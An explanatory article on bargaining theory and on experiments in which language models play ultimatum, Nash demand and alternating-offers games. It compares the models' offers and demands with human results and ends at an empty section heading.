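# How language-model agents divide surplus in bargaining experiments

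## What is a bargaining surplus, and how do theory and people divide it?

Bargaining is how two or more parties decide how to share something they can have only if they agree. Economists have written theories of it since at least the 1930s, and researchers have run bargaining experiments on volunteers since at least 1960. From about 2023, researchers began running the same experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models bargain against copies of themselves, other models and people, and the researchers record how much each party gets. The results matter because people increasingly let such systems make decisions for them. The results may also matter beyond money, since AI systems that merged their goals into one system would need a rule for how much each goal counts.

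### Surplus, disagreement payoff, pie share, Pareto frontier

Suppose a seller can supply a lamp at a cost of 40 and a buyer would pay up to 60 for it. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than no sale. Their combined gain, 60 minus 40, is 20, and is called the surplus, or the pie. A price of 50 splits it equally, 10 each. A price of 57 leaves the pie at 20 but gives the seller 17 and the buyer 3. The seller's pie share, the fraction of the surplus she obtains, is then 85 per cent.

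A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the talks fail. Here that is zero for both sides, because the seller doesn't make the lamp and the buyer keeps his money. Negotiation teachers call this payoff a BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models adapted from business-school exercises, defines a party's surplus as the value of the deal to that party minus its BATNA. The total pie is the sum of the two surpluses, and a party's pie share is its surplus divided by that sum.

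When a buyer and seller bargain only over price, a higher price helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer. If they also bargain over delivery date, some deals can be better for both than others. Suppose fast delivery is worth 6 more to the buyer and costs the seller 2 more. If slow delivery at a price of 50 gives each party a surplus of 10, fast delivery at 54 gives each 12. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that cannot be improved for one party without harming the other. Slow delivery at 50 splits the surplus equally but lies inside the frontier, so an equal split does not prove that the two bargained well.

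### What self-interested players would do in three games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a fixed sum and a responder accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Suppose each player cares only about their own money and knows that the other does too. The responder prefers a penny to nothing, so she accepts any positive offer. The proposer foresees this and offers a penny. By the same reasoning, a seller who could name one final price for a lamp worth 60 to the buyer would ask 59.99. Reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, starting from any point in the game, including points that actual play never reaches.

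The prediction of a penny offer depends on that last condition, that nobody carries out a threat that costs her money once the offer is on the table. Suppose instead that a responder is set on refusing anything under half. If the proposer believes this, his best reply is to offer half, and neither gains by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that the same construction supports every possible division of the pie.

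In the Nash demand game, both players name a demand at the same time. If the demands fit within the pie, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. Self-interest rules out few divisions, because the best reply to a demand for 70 per cent is a demand for 30, and the best reply to 30 is 70. Any two demands that exactly use up the pie therefore form an equilibrium. Two demands for the whole pie also form an equilibrium, even though both players then get only their disagreement payoffs, since neither gains by backing down alone. An even split is the obvious guess for two people who cannot talk. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, derives an exact 50–50 split from a model in which bargainers choose how tough to be. Toughness risks a breakdown, and the bargainer with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

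In alternating-offers bargaining the players take turns to propose, and delay costs them something. The usual measure of that cost is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the part of a payoff's value that survives one round of waiting. At 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now. A patient player has a discount factor near 1. This is the model of Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. With no deadline, and with both discount factors known to both players, it has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. The players agree in the first round, and the first proposer's share is

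(1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

where d1 is the first proposer's discount factor and d2 the other player's.

To derive the formula, let x be the share that player 1 keeps whenever she proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps whenever he does. Player 2 will accept 1 − x only if it is at least d2·y, which is what waiting a round and proposing himself is worth to him. Player 1 has no reason to offer more than that, so 1 − x = d2·y. With the roles swapped, 1 − y = d1·x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·x, which rearranges into the formula.

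| First proposer's discount factor | Other player's discount factor | First proposer's share | Lamp price if the seller proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 50.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% | 54.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | 47.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 50.05 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 60.00 |

Going first gains a player about three points when both players lose a tenth of the value per round, and almost nothing when both are very patient. A difference in patience has a far larger effect. The bottom row is the ultimatum game again, because a responder who places no value on tomorrow's money has to accept whatever is offered today.

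These numbers depend on how delay reduces the players' payoffs. Rubinstein proved that if each player instead loses a fixed sum per round, and the first proposer loses less than the other player, she gets the entire pie, however small the difference. A known deadline also matters, because whoever proposes in the last round is in effect making an ultimatum.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Another approach ignores who speaks when and asks what division a reasonable rule would pick. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from a few general assumptions about the parties and showed that they lead to a single answer. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs:

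(u1 − b1) × (u2 − b2)

where u is what a party gets from the deal and b is its disagreement payoff. For the lamp this is (price − 40) × (60 − price). At 57 the product is 17 × 3 = 51; at 50 it reaches its maximum, 10 × 10 = 100.

If the seller also has a firm offer of 46 from a second customer, her disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 6. The product becomes (price − 46) × (60 − price), which is largest at a price of 53. She then gains 13 over her cost instead of 10, or 65 per cent of the original surplus of 20. When the two sides bargain over money, the rule gives each its disagreement payoff and splits the rest equally.

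The second customer has also shrunk the surplus, from 20 to 14, because a sale to the first buyer now creates only 14 more than the seller could get anyway. The seller takes 7 of the 14, so her pie share, as Zhu and colleagues define it, is 50 per cent both before and after, even though she earns more. A researcher who divided by the original 20 would find that her share rose from 50 to 65 per cent, so anyone making claims about the effect of bargaining power needs to say which denominator they used.

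Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the four assumptions that single out Nash's solution. The deal must lie on the Pareto frontier. Parties in identical positions must get identical amounts. Changing the units of a party's utility must not change the deal. Removing a deal that would not have been chosen must not change the choice. Nash also reached the solution a second way, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), by modelling the negotiation itself as a game with moves. Baumann notes that the alternating-offers model approaches the same solution as the players become more patient. The 0.99 row in the table is already very close to it.

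The fourth assumption is the one people argue about. Suppose a law forbids lamp prices below 48. Nash's solution stays at 50, since no one was going to settle below 48. But the most the buyer could hope to gain has dropped from 20 to 12, which arguably should weaken him. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which puts the price at 52.50. The seller gets 12.50 out of a possible 20, and the buyer gets 7.50 out of a possible 12. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of gains, doesn't determine a price for the lamp, because every price between 48 and 60 yields a sum of 20. In other problems it can leave one party worse off than no deal, which is why, according to Baumann, theorists don't usually count it as a bargaining solution.

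### What people do

The first ultimatum experiment came out of a 1977 workshop that offered game theorists and social psychologists funds for experiments. Werner Güth received 1,000 German marks, and he and his students Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the results in 1982. Proposers divided pies of 4 to 10 marks and offered responders 36.7 per cent on average. One responder rejected 1.20 marks from a pie of 4, or 30 per cent, and so received nothing.

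*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 per cent and a mean rejection rate of 16.2 per cent. Average offers varied widely between studies. In one, 21 participants in Peru dividing 160 dollars offered 26 per cent on average, and in another, 11 participants in Japan dividing 50 dollars offered 51 per cent. Even going from the smallest pie in the data to the largest, relative to national income per head, lowers the offered share by less than six percentage points.

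Half is the most common offer, and Güth and Kocher call this "an extremely robust phenomenon". Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, but acceptance quickly approaches zero for offers below 20 per cent. Low offers are therefore a bad plan for proposers. If one responder in three accepted a fifth of the pie, a proposer who offered that much could expect to earn about 27 per cent, against 50 per cent from an equal split that everyone accepts.

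A generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from a taste for fairness or a fear of rejection, and the game alone cannot separate the two. *Social preferences across different populations*, a set of meta-analyses, covers both this game and the dictator game, in which the second player cannot reject the offer. Equal splits also depend on how players got their roles. When experimenters auctioned the two roles, participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and responders typically got about a third. Players who have paid for their position, or earned it by doing well in a quiz, seem to feel entitled to use it.

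People follow backward induction no better when there are more rounds. The clearest case in Güth and Kocher's survey is a two-round game in which the pie shrinks after a refusal to either a tenth or nine tenths of its size. Under backward induction, one of the two players should end up with only a tenth of the original pie, but this never happened. In a later experiment, software tracked which figures participants looked at. They made their early offers before looking up the pie sizes of the later rounds, which they needed to reason backwards. An early study by Binmore and colleagues gave the theory more support, at least among players with a little practice, but most later work went against it.

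### How a language model becomes a player

To have a language model bargain, experimenters describe the rules, the payoffs and the model's role in a prompt and ask for a reply in a fixed format. A program extracts the move from the reply, then calculates the payoffs or passes the move to the other player.

The basic prompt in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) is two sentences and a question. The model has 10 dollars to divide between itself and another AI model. If the other model accepts the proposal, both get the proposed amounts, and if it declines, both get nothing. The question is how much the model proposes and why. A standing instruction requires the answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to distribute. Araujo and Uhlig discard replies whose amounts don't add up to the total. They vary the total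 from 10 to 10,000 dollars, change whether each side is a person or an AI, and clear the model's context between runs so that no run affects the next. They began with 100 runs per combination and dropped to 50 because the answers hardly varied. This low variation also means that 50 runs of one model are closer to asking one person 50 times than to asking 50 people.

Longer games need a system to pass messages between the players. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) provides one for alternating offers, haggling over a price, and persuasion. In the price game, it treats the midpoint between the seller's and the buyer's valuations as the fairest price, which for the lamp is 50. In one sample game, Alice and Bob have ten rounds to divide 1,000 dollars. With each round of delay, the money loses 10 per cent of its value for Bob and none for Alice. Alice first asks for 900 and calls this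 a fair start. Bob refuses and proposes 500 each, calling it the fairest way to begin, and Alice accepts.

Without a deadline, Rubinstein's formula would give Alice the whole $1,000 because she loses nothing by waiting. But this game has ten rounds, and Bob proposes in the tenth, where he could claim everything. Reasoning back from there, Alice should offer him about $590 in round one and keep $410. She asked for more than twice her $410 share, then settled for slightly more than $410. One game proves nothing about models in general, but it does show that changing a single line of the prompt can reverse which player the "rational" benchmark favors. A reader therefore has to know the exact rules before calling a split generous or greedy.

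Zhu and colleagues let two negotiators exchange open-ended messages for up to six rounds, and neither sees the other's payoffs. At the end, each side writes out the agreed terms in a structured form, and a program checks that the two versions match and converts them into payoffs. If there is no deal, each side gets its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA).

These experiments pair a model either with a copy of itself (self-play) or with a different model (cross-play). Self-play shows how large a pie the two copies create and whether one seat, such as the seller's, does better than the other. It cannot show whether a model is a strong or weak bargainer, because the model's average share over both seats is always 50 per cent. Zhu and colleagues therefore use self-play, which they call mirror-play, to measure the total pie, with 20 games per model, and cross-play to rank the models.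 In cross-play, each model meets each opponent six times in each role, and they balance who speaks first. Shapira and colleagues ran 13 models, most of them released in 2024, in all 169 ordered pairings, including self-play.

Fairness scores can also mislead. Shapira and colleagues score an equal division as 1 and a split where one player takes everything as 0. Because the scale uses the squared distance from one half, a 70–30 split still scores 0.84. A game that ends without agreement scores 1, because both players get the same amount, zero. A high average can therefore hide both lopsided deals and failed ones, so the raw pie shares are safer to read.

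Whatever their design, experiments on language models differ from the human experiments in one respect, which is that the models take no money home. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies without real money at stake from their meta-analysis to keep the results comparable, so none of the language-model experiments would have qualified.

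## What do language models offer and accept in the ultimatum game?

People playing the ultimatum game mostly offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money. Language models show no such consistency. Araujo and Uhlig tested six of them for a paper published in early 2026, and their average offers ranged from 7.5 to 68 per cent.

### Six models, sixteen conditions

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models. They ran the five with public weights on a consumer notebook computer: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. They accessed the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, over the internet. None of the six was among the largest models of its day, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

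Each model made offers under sixteen conditions, which combined four sums of money with four pairings of players. The model proposed either for itself or as adviser to a person, and faced either a person or another AI. In separate prompts, Araujo and Uhlig asked for the lowest share the model would accept if someone else were dividing the money.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept |
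|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

On average, every model offered more than the minimum it would accept as responder. The gap is widest for the two Llama models, at more than 30 points each. A proposer that expected its opponent to have the same minimum could have kept much more.

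Araujo and Uhlig sort the behaviour into three patterns. In "Spock Mode", named after the Star Trek character, a model maximises its payoff by offering next to nothing and accepting offers of next to nothing. In "Human Mode", it offers close to half and rejects low offers. They expected these two patterns but were surprised by the third, "Altruistic Mode", in which the proposer gives away considerably more than half. The same model can show all three patterns as the conditions change.

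The reasons given for the offers vary too. GPT-5 mini offered 1 per cent, reasoning that a rational responder takes any positive amount. DeepSeek recommended an equal split of $10 so that both sides would have an incentive to accept. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance as likely as possible. Many of the generous answers similarly treat rejection as the main danger and each extra dollar as a way to make it less likely. Offering more than half gains little, at least with human responders, because they almost always accept half.

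Some of the models' stated reasons use game theory loosely. In a few, the model calls the game zero-sum or recommends tit-for-tat, which needs repeated play. Araujo and Uhlig also count it as an error when a model calls an over-generous split a Nash equilibrium. That label can be correct, because any split can be a Nash equilibrium, though only the stingiest is subgame-perfect. As Araujo and Uhlig warn, a stated reason doesn't reliably show how the model arrived at its number.

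### Stakes and players

The averages in the table hide large differences between conditions. Llama 3.3 70B offers 44 per cent on average, which looks very human. In the regression that Araujo and Uhlig single out, it offers about 92 per cent of $10 when it plays for itself against another AI, but suggests about 20 per cent when it advises a person in the same position.

The figure of 20 comes from a regression that adds up separate effects for the stake, the proposer and the responder. Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression lets the three interact, and its advice to a person facing an AI is about 7 per cent. The next table gives the offers this regression implies for three models at $10 and $10,000, with estimates below 0 or above 100 set to those limits. The regression accounts for 85 to 94 per cent of the variation in these models' offers.

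| Proposer and responder | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for itself, to an AI | 54% → 6% | 50% → 5% | 92% → 100% |
| Model for itself, to a person | 50% → 50% | 11% → 29% | 100% → 32% |
| Person advised by the model, to an AI | 10% → 10% | 0% → 86% | 7% → 0% |
| Person advised by the model, to a person | 49% → 46% | 0% → 7% | 1% → 34% |

DeepSeek's results make some sense. It splits the money evenly whenever a person will respond and offers machines a smaller share, especially when the stakes are large. Gemma's results are hard to explain on any theory. It advises a person facing an AI to offer nothing out of $10 but most of $10,000.

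Averaged over the pairings, each tenfold rise in the sum lowered the share offered by about 5 percentage points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 9 for the larger Llama and 13 for the smaller. It raised Gemma's offer by 6 points and did not change GPT-5 mini's. From $10 to $10,000, the smaller Llama's offer therefore falls by about 40 points, far more than human offers fall as the sum grows.

The prompts differ in wording as well as in whose money is at stake. The prompt begins "You have $10 to distribute" when the model plays for itself, and "I need your help with an economic problem" when it advises a person. The word "economic" may well steer a model towards the textbook answer, and Araujo and Uhlig did not test the advisory prompt without it. The drop from 92 per cent might therefore come from the model favouring the user, from the hint of an economics exercise, or both.

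### Money left on the table

To find out whether the models were trying to maximise the proposer's income, Araujo and Uhlig compared what each proposer would earn with the most it could have earned. Let U be the sum to divide, T the smallest amount the responder would accept, and K the amount the proposer keeps. The most the proposer can earn is U − T. If the offer is at least T the proposer earns K, and otherwise nothing. The forgone share is

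(U − T − earnings) / (U − T)

For a human responder, T, the smallest offer the responder accepts, is set at 25 per cent of the sum. For an AI responder, it is the average minimum that the same model had stated for that situation. With $10 and a human responder, the most a proposer can earn is therefore $7.50. An equal split earns $5, a third less than that maximum, and an offer of $9 earns $1, which is 87 per cent less. An offer of $1 is rejected and earns nothing.

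Offering too much and offering too little therefore lead to similar scores. Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself against an AI, forgoes 96 per cent because it gives nearly everything away. DeepSeek, advising a person who faces an AI, forgoes 100 per cent because it recommends offering a tenth, which is below the minimum it would itself demand as the AI on the other side. GPT-5 mini forgoes only 8 per cent when it plays for itself against an AI, but 96 per cent when it advises a person against one. Its stated minimum there is under 1 per cent, and by this calculation its offers were slightly below even that.

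Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models earn less than they could, especially when the responder is human, and suggest this may be further evidence that training has made the models too accommodating. The shortfall is real, given their assumptions about what responders accept, but it doesn't show that the models are too accommodating, since several of the largest losses come from proposers who offered too little. The measure also treats the responder's minimum as a fixed threshold that the proposer could have known, whereas real people become gradually less likely to accept as the offer falls. DeepSeek's advice to split almost equally between two human players forgoes 31 per cent by this measure, but may be close to the best a proposer can do in practice.

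### Does assistant training make models generous?

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) over-corrects towards politeness, and that this results in offers above half. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then train it to be an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, and in RLHF, it is rewarded for answers that people prefer.

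The paper's experiment can't settle this because it includes no base models, but its results count against a simple version of the idea. GPT-5 mini is also an assistant, yet it offers only 7.5 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes gives away nine tenths and sometimes almost nothing, though its training is the same in both cases.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a study of assigned characters in the ultimatum game, also blames RLHF.

 

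The study supports this by showing that GPT-4o's behaviour hardly changed when another model reworded its prompts. This rules out an accident of phrasing, but a habit that GPT-4o picked up from ordinary text before assistant training would be just as stable.

Fear of rejection can't fully explain generous offers, because Llama 3.1 8B also gives a large share in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that it gave 46 per cent on average, compared with about 28 per cent for humans. They then recorded the model's internal activity under prompts for a generous and a selfish character, and isolated the difference. Adding that difference back in, with no character in the prompt, raised both the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the minimum it would accept. Subtracting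 it lowered both. The model therefore has something like an internal control for sharing, but the experiment used only the assistant version, so it can't show when in training that control appeared.

Studies that compare stages of training mostly count against Araujo and Uhlig's suggestion, though they use other games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of models at three stages: base, fine-tuned, and fully trained with preferences or rewards. In one game, three copies of a model each decide whether to pay a cost that benefits the other two. Over 200 rounds, with the last forty visible to the models, base models paid about 54 per cent of the time, fine-tuned models 13 to 16 per cent, and fully trained models 9 to 12 per cent. The base models' rate may partly reflect random choice, since it was close to 50 per cent and hardly changed when the benefit to the others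 did. In single decisions, which are closer to the ultimatum game, the last stage of training raised contributions to a common pool by about 9 points over fine-tuning alone and barely changed giving.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their assistant versions at predicting what people do in games. In games with several rounds, the base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the assistant versions predicted better about four times out of five, and their predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium. If assistant training also moved a model's own play towards equilibrium, it should lower ultimatum offers towards the penny that standard theory predicts. But predicting other people's choices and making one's own are different tasks, so a model may predict near-equilibrium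 play and still make generous offers itself.

The direct test would be to give Araujo and Uhlig's prompts to one model family at each stage of its training, as Liu and colleagues did with their own games. None of these studies ran that test, so the role of assistant training remains a guess, and the current evidence for it is not especially strong.

### Envy and guilt

Economists have a standard way of putting a taste for fairness into numbers, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. A player's utility is her own money, minus a penalty for having less than the other player, minus another for having more:

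U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is her payoff and y is the other player's. α measures envy and β measures guilt. If α and β are both zero, she cares only about her own money.

A responder who accepts a share s, less than half, of a pie worth 1 gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), where α measures her envy. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and gives her 0. She therefore accepts when s is at least α / (1 + 2α), which is a third when α = 1 and a quarter when α = 0.5. If the proposer's guilt, β, is above one half, each dollar he hands over, up to an equal split, reduces his guilt by the equivalent of more than a dollar, so he offers half even if the responder cannot refuse. If β is below one half, he offers the least that he expects her to accept. Typical human estimates are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

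The model cannot explain the 68 per cent offer in Altruistic Mode. Once an offer exceeds half, raising it further leaves the proposer with less money and more envy, so no positive values of α and β can produce an offer that high.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted the formula to chatbots from 2023 and early 2024, using pies of $2 to $10 and 100 runs per setting. Six models passed a preliminary check that they could work out both players' payoffs. Their average offers, as a share of the pie, were 46 per cent for GPT-4, 47 for GPT-4 Turbo, 50 for Claude 2.1, 51 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 56 for Llama 2 13B and 62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the models accepted lower offers than people do, so their fitted envy was lower and their fitted guilt higher. Llama 2 13B rejected every offer, so its envy was too large to plot.

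The guilt figures need careful reading because Ross and colleagues compute β as 1 minus the average share offered, which gives more generous models lower guilt. GPT-4, which offers 46 per cent on average, gets 0.54. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most generous of the six models, gets 0.38, but in the Fehr–Schmidt model a proposer with that value offers the least he expects the responder to accept.

A smaller problem is that their method can produce a positive envy figure for a responder who shows no envy. They compute envy, α, as m / (P − 2m), where P is the pie and m is the lowest offer the model usually accepts. Offers come in whole dollars, so a responder who takes any positive offer has m = 1, which gives an envy of 0.5 with a $4 pie. The same problem probably affects *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), which repeated the exercise on Google's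 Gemma 7B, also with pies of $2 to $10. Gemma accepted nearly every positive offer, yet its envy came out at 0.454. It offered 46 to 48 per cent, and its guilt came out at 0.542. The paper concludes that the model reverses the human pattern, in which envy exceeds guilt. Gemma's raw behaviour broadly supports this, since it shared almost equally and hardly ever punished, but the two estimates add little to that evidence.

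### From one GPT to many models

The earliest studies mostly tested whether a GPT model played like a person. Fulin Guo argued in 2023 that ChatGPT's play in the ultimatum game was largely human-like. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues told GPT-4 to impersonate "a human called Jerry" and respond to every possible offer out of $10. They trained a small program to copy the answers, and a second program learned by trial and error what to offer it. The copy refused offers under 20 per cent, and the second program settled on offering $2. When Jerry was described as someone who "cares a lot about fairness", it settled on offering about half. These results are evidence of how GPT-4 predicts people will behave, but they can't show how it plays without a persona.

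*Assessing Social Alignment* (December 2024) reports that, without an assigned personality, GPT-3.5 rejected offers more often than people do, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected them less often.

In the same study, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B behaved more like people, but they switched from mostly rejecting to mostly accepting over a narrower range of offers than people did.

As of August 2026, offers varied widely, even among models of similar size. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models with 100 points to divide. Seven offered between 47 and 51 per cent, one offered 60 and three offered 20 to 22. Only Qwen2.5 14B matched the human average of 40. Size doesn't explain the differences. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 4B, 14B and 32B models offered about half, while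 the 8B model offered 22 per cent.

Bin Tareaf's test of responders reveals more than asking them for a minimum. He gave each model a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points, then repeated the series with one rule changed. A responder who refused now received 40 points, which made refusing the better choice for any offer under 40. Only one of the twelve models moved its threshold to the right place, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, which was also the only one with special training in reasoning. It refused offers of up to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3 8B accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3 32B had no threshold under the ordinary rules but acquired one at 30 under the new ones, refusing 30 and accepting 33 and 37. People often refuse less than about a third of the pie, and Bin Tareaf thinks the model remembered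 this boundary from accounts of human experiments, since the payoffs called for a different one. Two other models refused nearly every offer under the ordinary rules, where refusing earns nothing. A responder's refusals can therefore come from a sense of fairness, a sound calculation, a memory of the literature or confusion, and the overall rejection rate does not distinguish between them.

### What people think an AI should offer

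Whether an offer of 7.5 per cent is worse than one of 68 per cent depends partly on what people want from a machine that bargains for them. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was on a four-point scale. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own view.

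In the British survey, 1,153 people rated how proper each way of dividing £10 was in the dictator game. Half judged a human dictator, and half judged a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated the equal split highest, but the model got lower ratings than the human for the same division in eight of the eleven cases, from giving nothing to giving £7. The gap was largest around £4 and £5, so even a fair division seemed somewhat less proper when a model had made it.

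In the American survey, 1,505 people rated rejections in the ultimatum game, but not offers. They found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of 6 or more out of 10 when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou attribute this to such an offer being unfair to the person the model works for. Raters did not object to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

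By this standard, the models at both ends of Araujo and Uhlig's range fail. Of their six models, only DeepSeek stayed near an equal split with a human responder at every stake. But the raters were judging a stranger who had delegated the decision. Nobody asked them what they would want from a model dividing their own money, and a person can think an equal split is proper and still hope their own agent gets them a little more.

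## Do language models split equally when neither side has the last word?

In the ultimatum game, language models' offers ranged from almost nothing to two thirds of the money. The range narrows when both players can name a share or make counteroffers, and most models ask for half or somewhat less. That is close to an equal split, but the difference can cost both players a good part of the money.

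### Why half stands out

In the Nash demand game, 50–50 and 70–30 are both equilibria, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which split the players choose. Players can face the same problem even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose two people win a prize if they separately write down the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs win, yet people often match because many write 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Each player picks it because she expects the other to pick it, and expects the other to expect the same of her.

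*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a focal point can arise, and the same reasoning applies to dividing a surplus. Equilibria that nothing in the game tells apart belong to the same group, and if one equilibrium has a group to itself, both players can pick it out. With 100 tokens, swapping the two players turns 70–30 into 30–70, so a player who hopes for 70–30 has no grounds for thinking that the other will settle on it rather than on 30–70. Only 50–50 stays the same after the swap, so it has a group to itself.

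The symmetry argument for an equal split works only if the players are interchangeable. If one of them loses more from delay, swapping them changes the game. The argument also fails if the players notice different things. Someone who paid two thirds of a joint purchase may find a two-thirds share obvious, while her partner finds half obvious.

To see whether language models and people find the same answers obvious, Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question lists a few options, and in the version discussed here both players earn points only if they choose the same one. The coordination score is the chance that two randomly drawn players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. People scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham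 ones. Meta's 70B Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50, and Alibaba's 72B Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. These model scores come from pairing each model with others of its own family, which makes matching easier. When models from different developers were pooled, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

When the models failed to match a partner's choice, their own choices were odd. When asked to pick the same prize as a partner from five options, people overwhelmingly chose money, while models most often chose chocolate. From a list of years whose last entry was 2000, many models chose 1979, the only prime number. More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

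On the Nottingham questions, the models also leaned towards options in the middle of a range. When the pie is 100 tokens, 50 is both the middle of the scale and the equal split, so a demand for 50 doesn't show that a model cares about equality. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making each token worth twice as much to one player, since equal earnings would then require unequal numbers of tokens.

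### What 25 models demanded

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the Nash demand game. In this game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. Like most of the other games, it runs for ten rounds, and both players see all previous rounds.

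Sixteen of the models, mostly small and cheap ones, played against each other and themselves, five times per pairing in each game. The other nine were larger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, once per program in each game.

Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent of the pie on average. OpenAI's newest models demanded more, though Affonso gives no figure for them. When models played each other, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, two of OpenAI's newest small models, played in those games, so these two probably demanded about half.

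Demands this modest are expensive. If two players each ask for 32, they leave 36 tokens that nobody gets.

| First demand | Second demand | What the players get | Left unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 32 and 32 | 36 |
| 41 | 41 | 41 and 41 | 18 |
| 32 | 51 | 32 and 51 | 17 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| 51 | 51 | 0 and 0 | 100 |

The last two rows show why a careful player might still ask for less than half. A player who asks for one token too few loses only that token, while a player who asks for one too many gets nothing. Suppose a demand for 50 clashes with the other player's demand with probability q, and a lower demand d never clashes. Asking for 50 earns 50 × (1 − q) on average, so the lower demand is better only if q is above 1 − d/50. That threshold is 18 per cent for a demand of 41 and 36 per cent for a demand of 32, so asking for 32 makes sense only if the player expects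 more than a third of opponents to ask for over half. That expectation looks too pessimistic when the highest average demand was 51, but an average can hide a minority of very greedy demands, and Affonso does not report how often demands clashed.

The low figures for Anthropic's models may not reflect modesty, because four of the six are large models that played only against fixed programs. Against a program that always asks for 60, demanding 40 is the best reply whether or not a model is modest. Affonso also calculates a demand figure for all three negotiation games in the set, including alternating offers, so the range of 32 to 51 may not describe the demand game alone.

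### Cooperative models and modest demands

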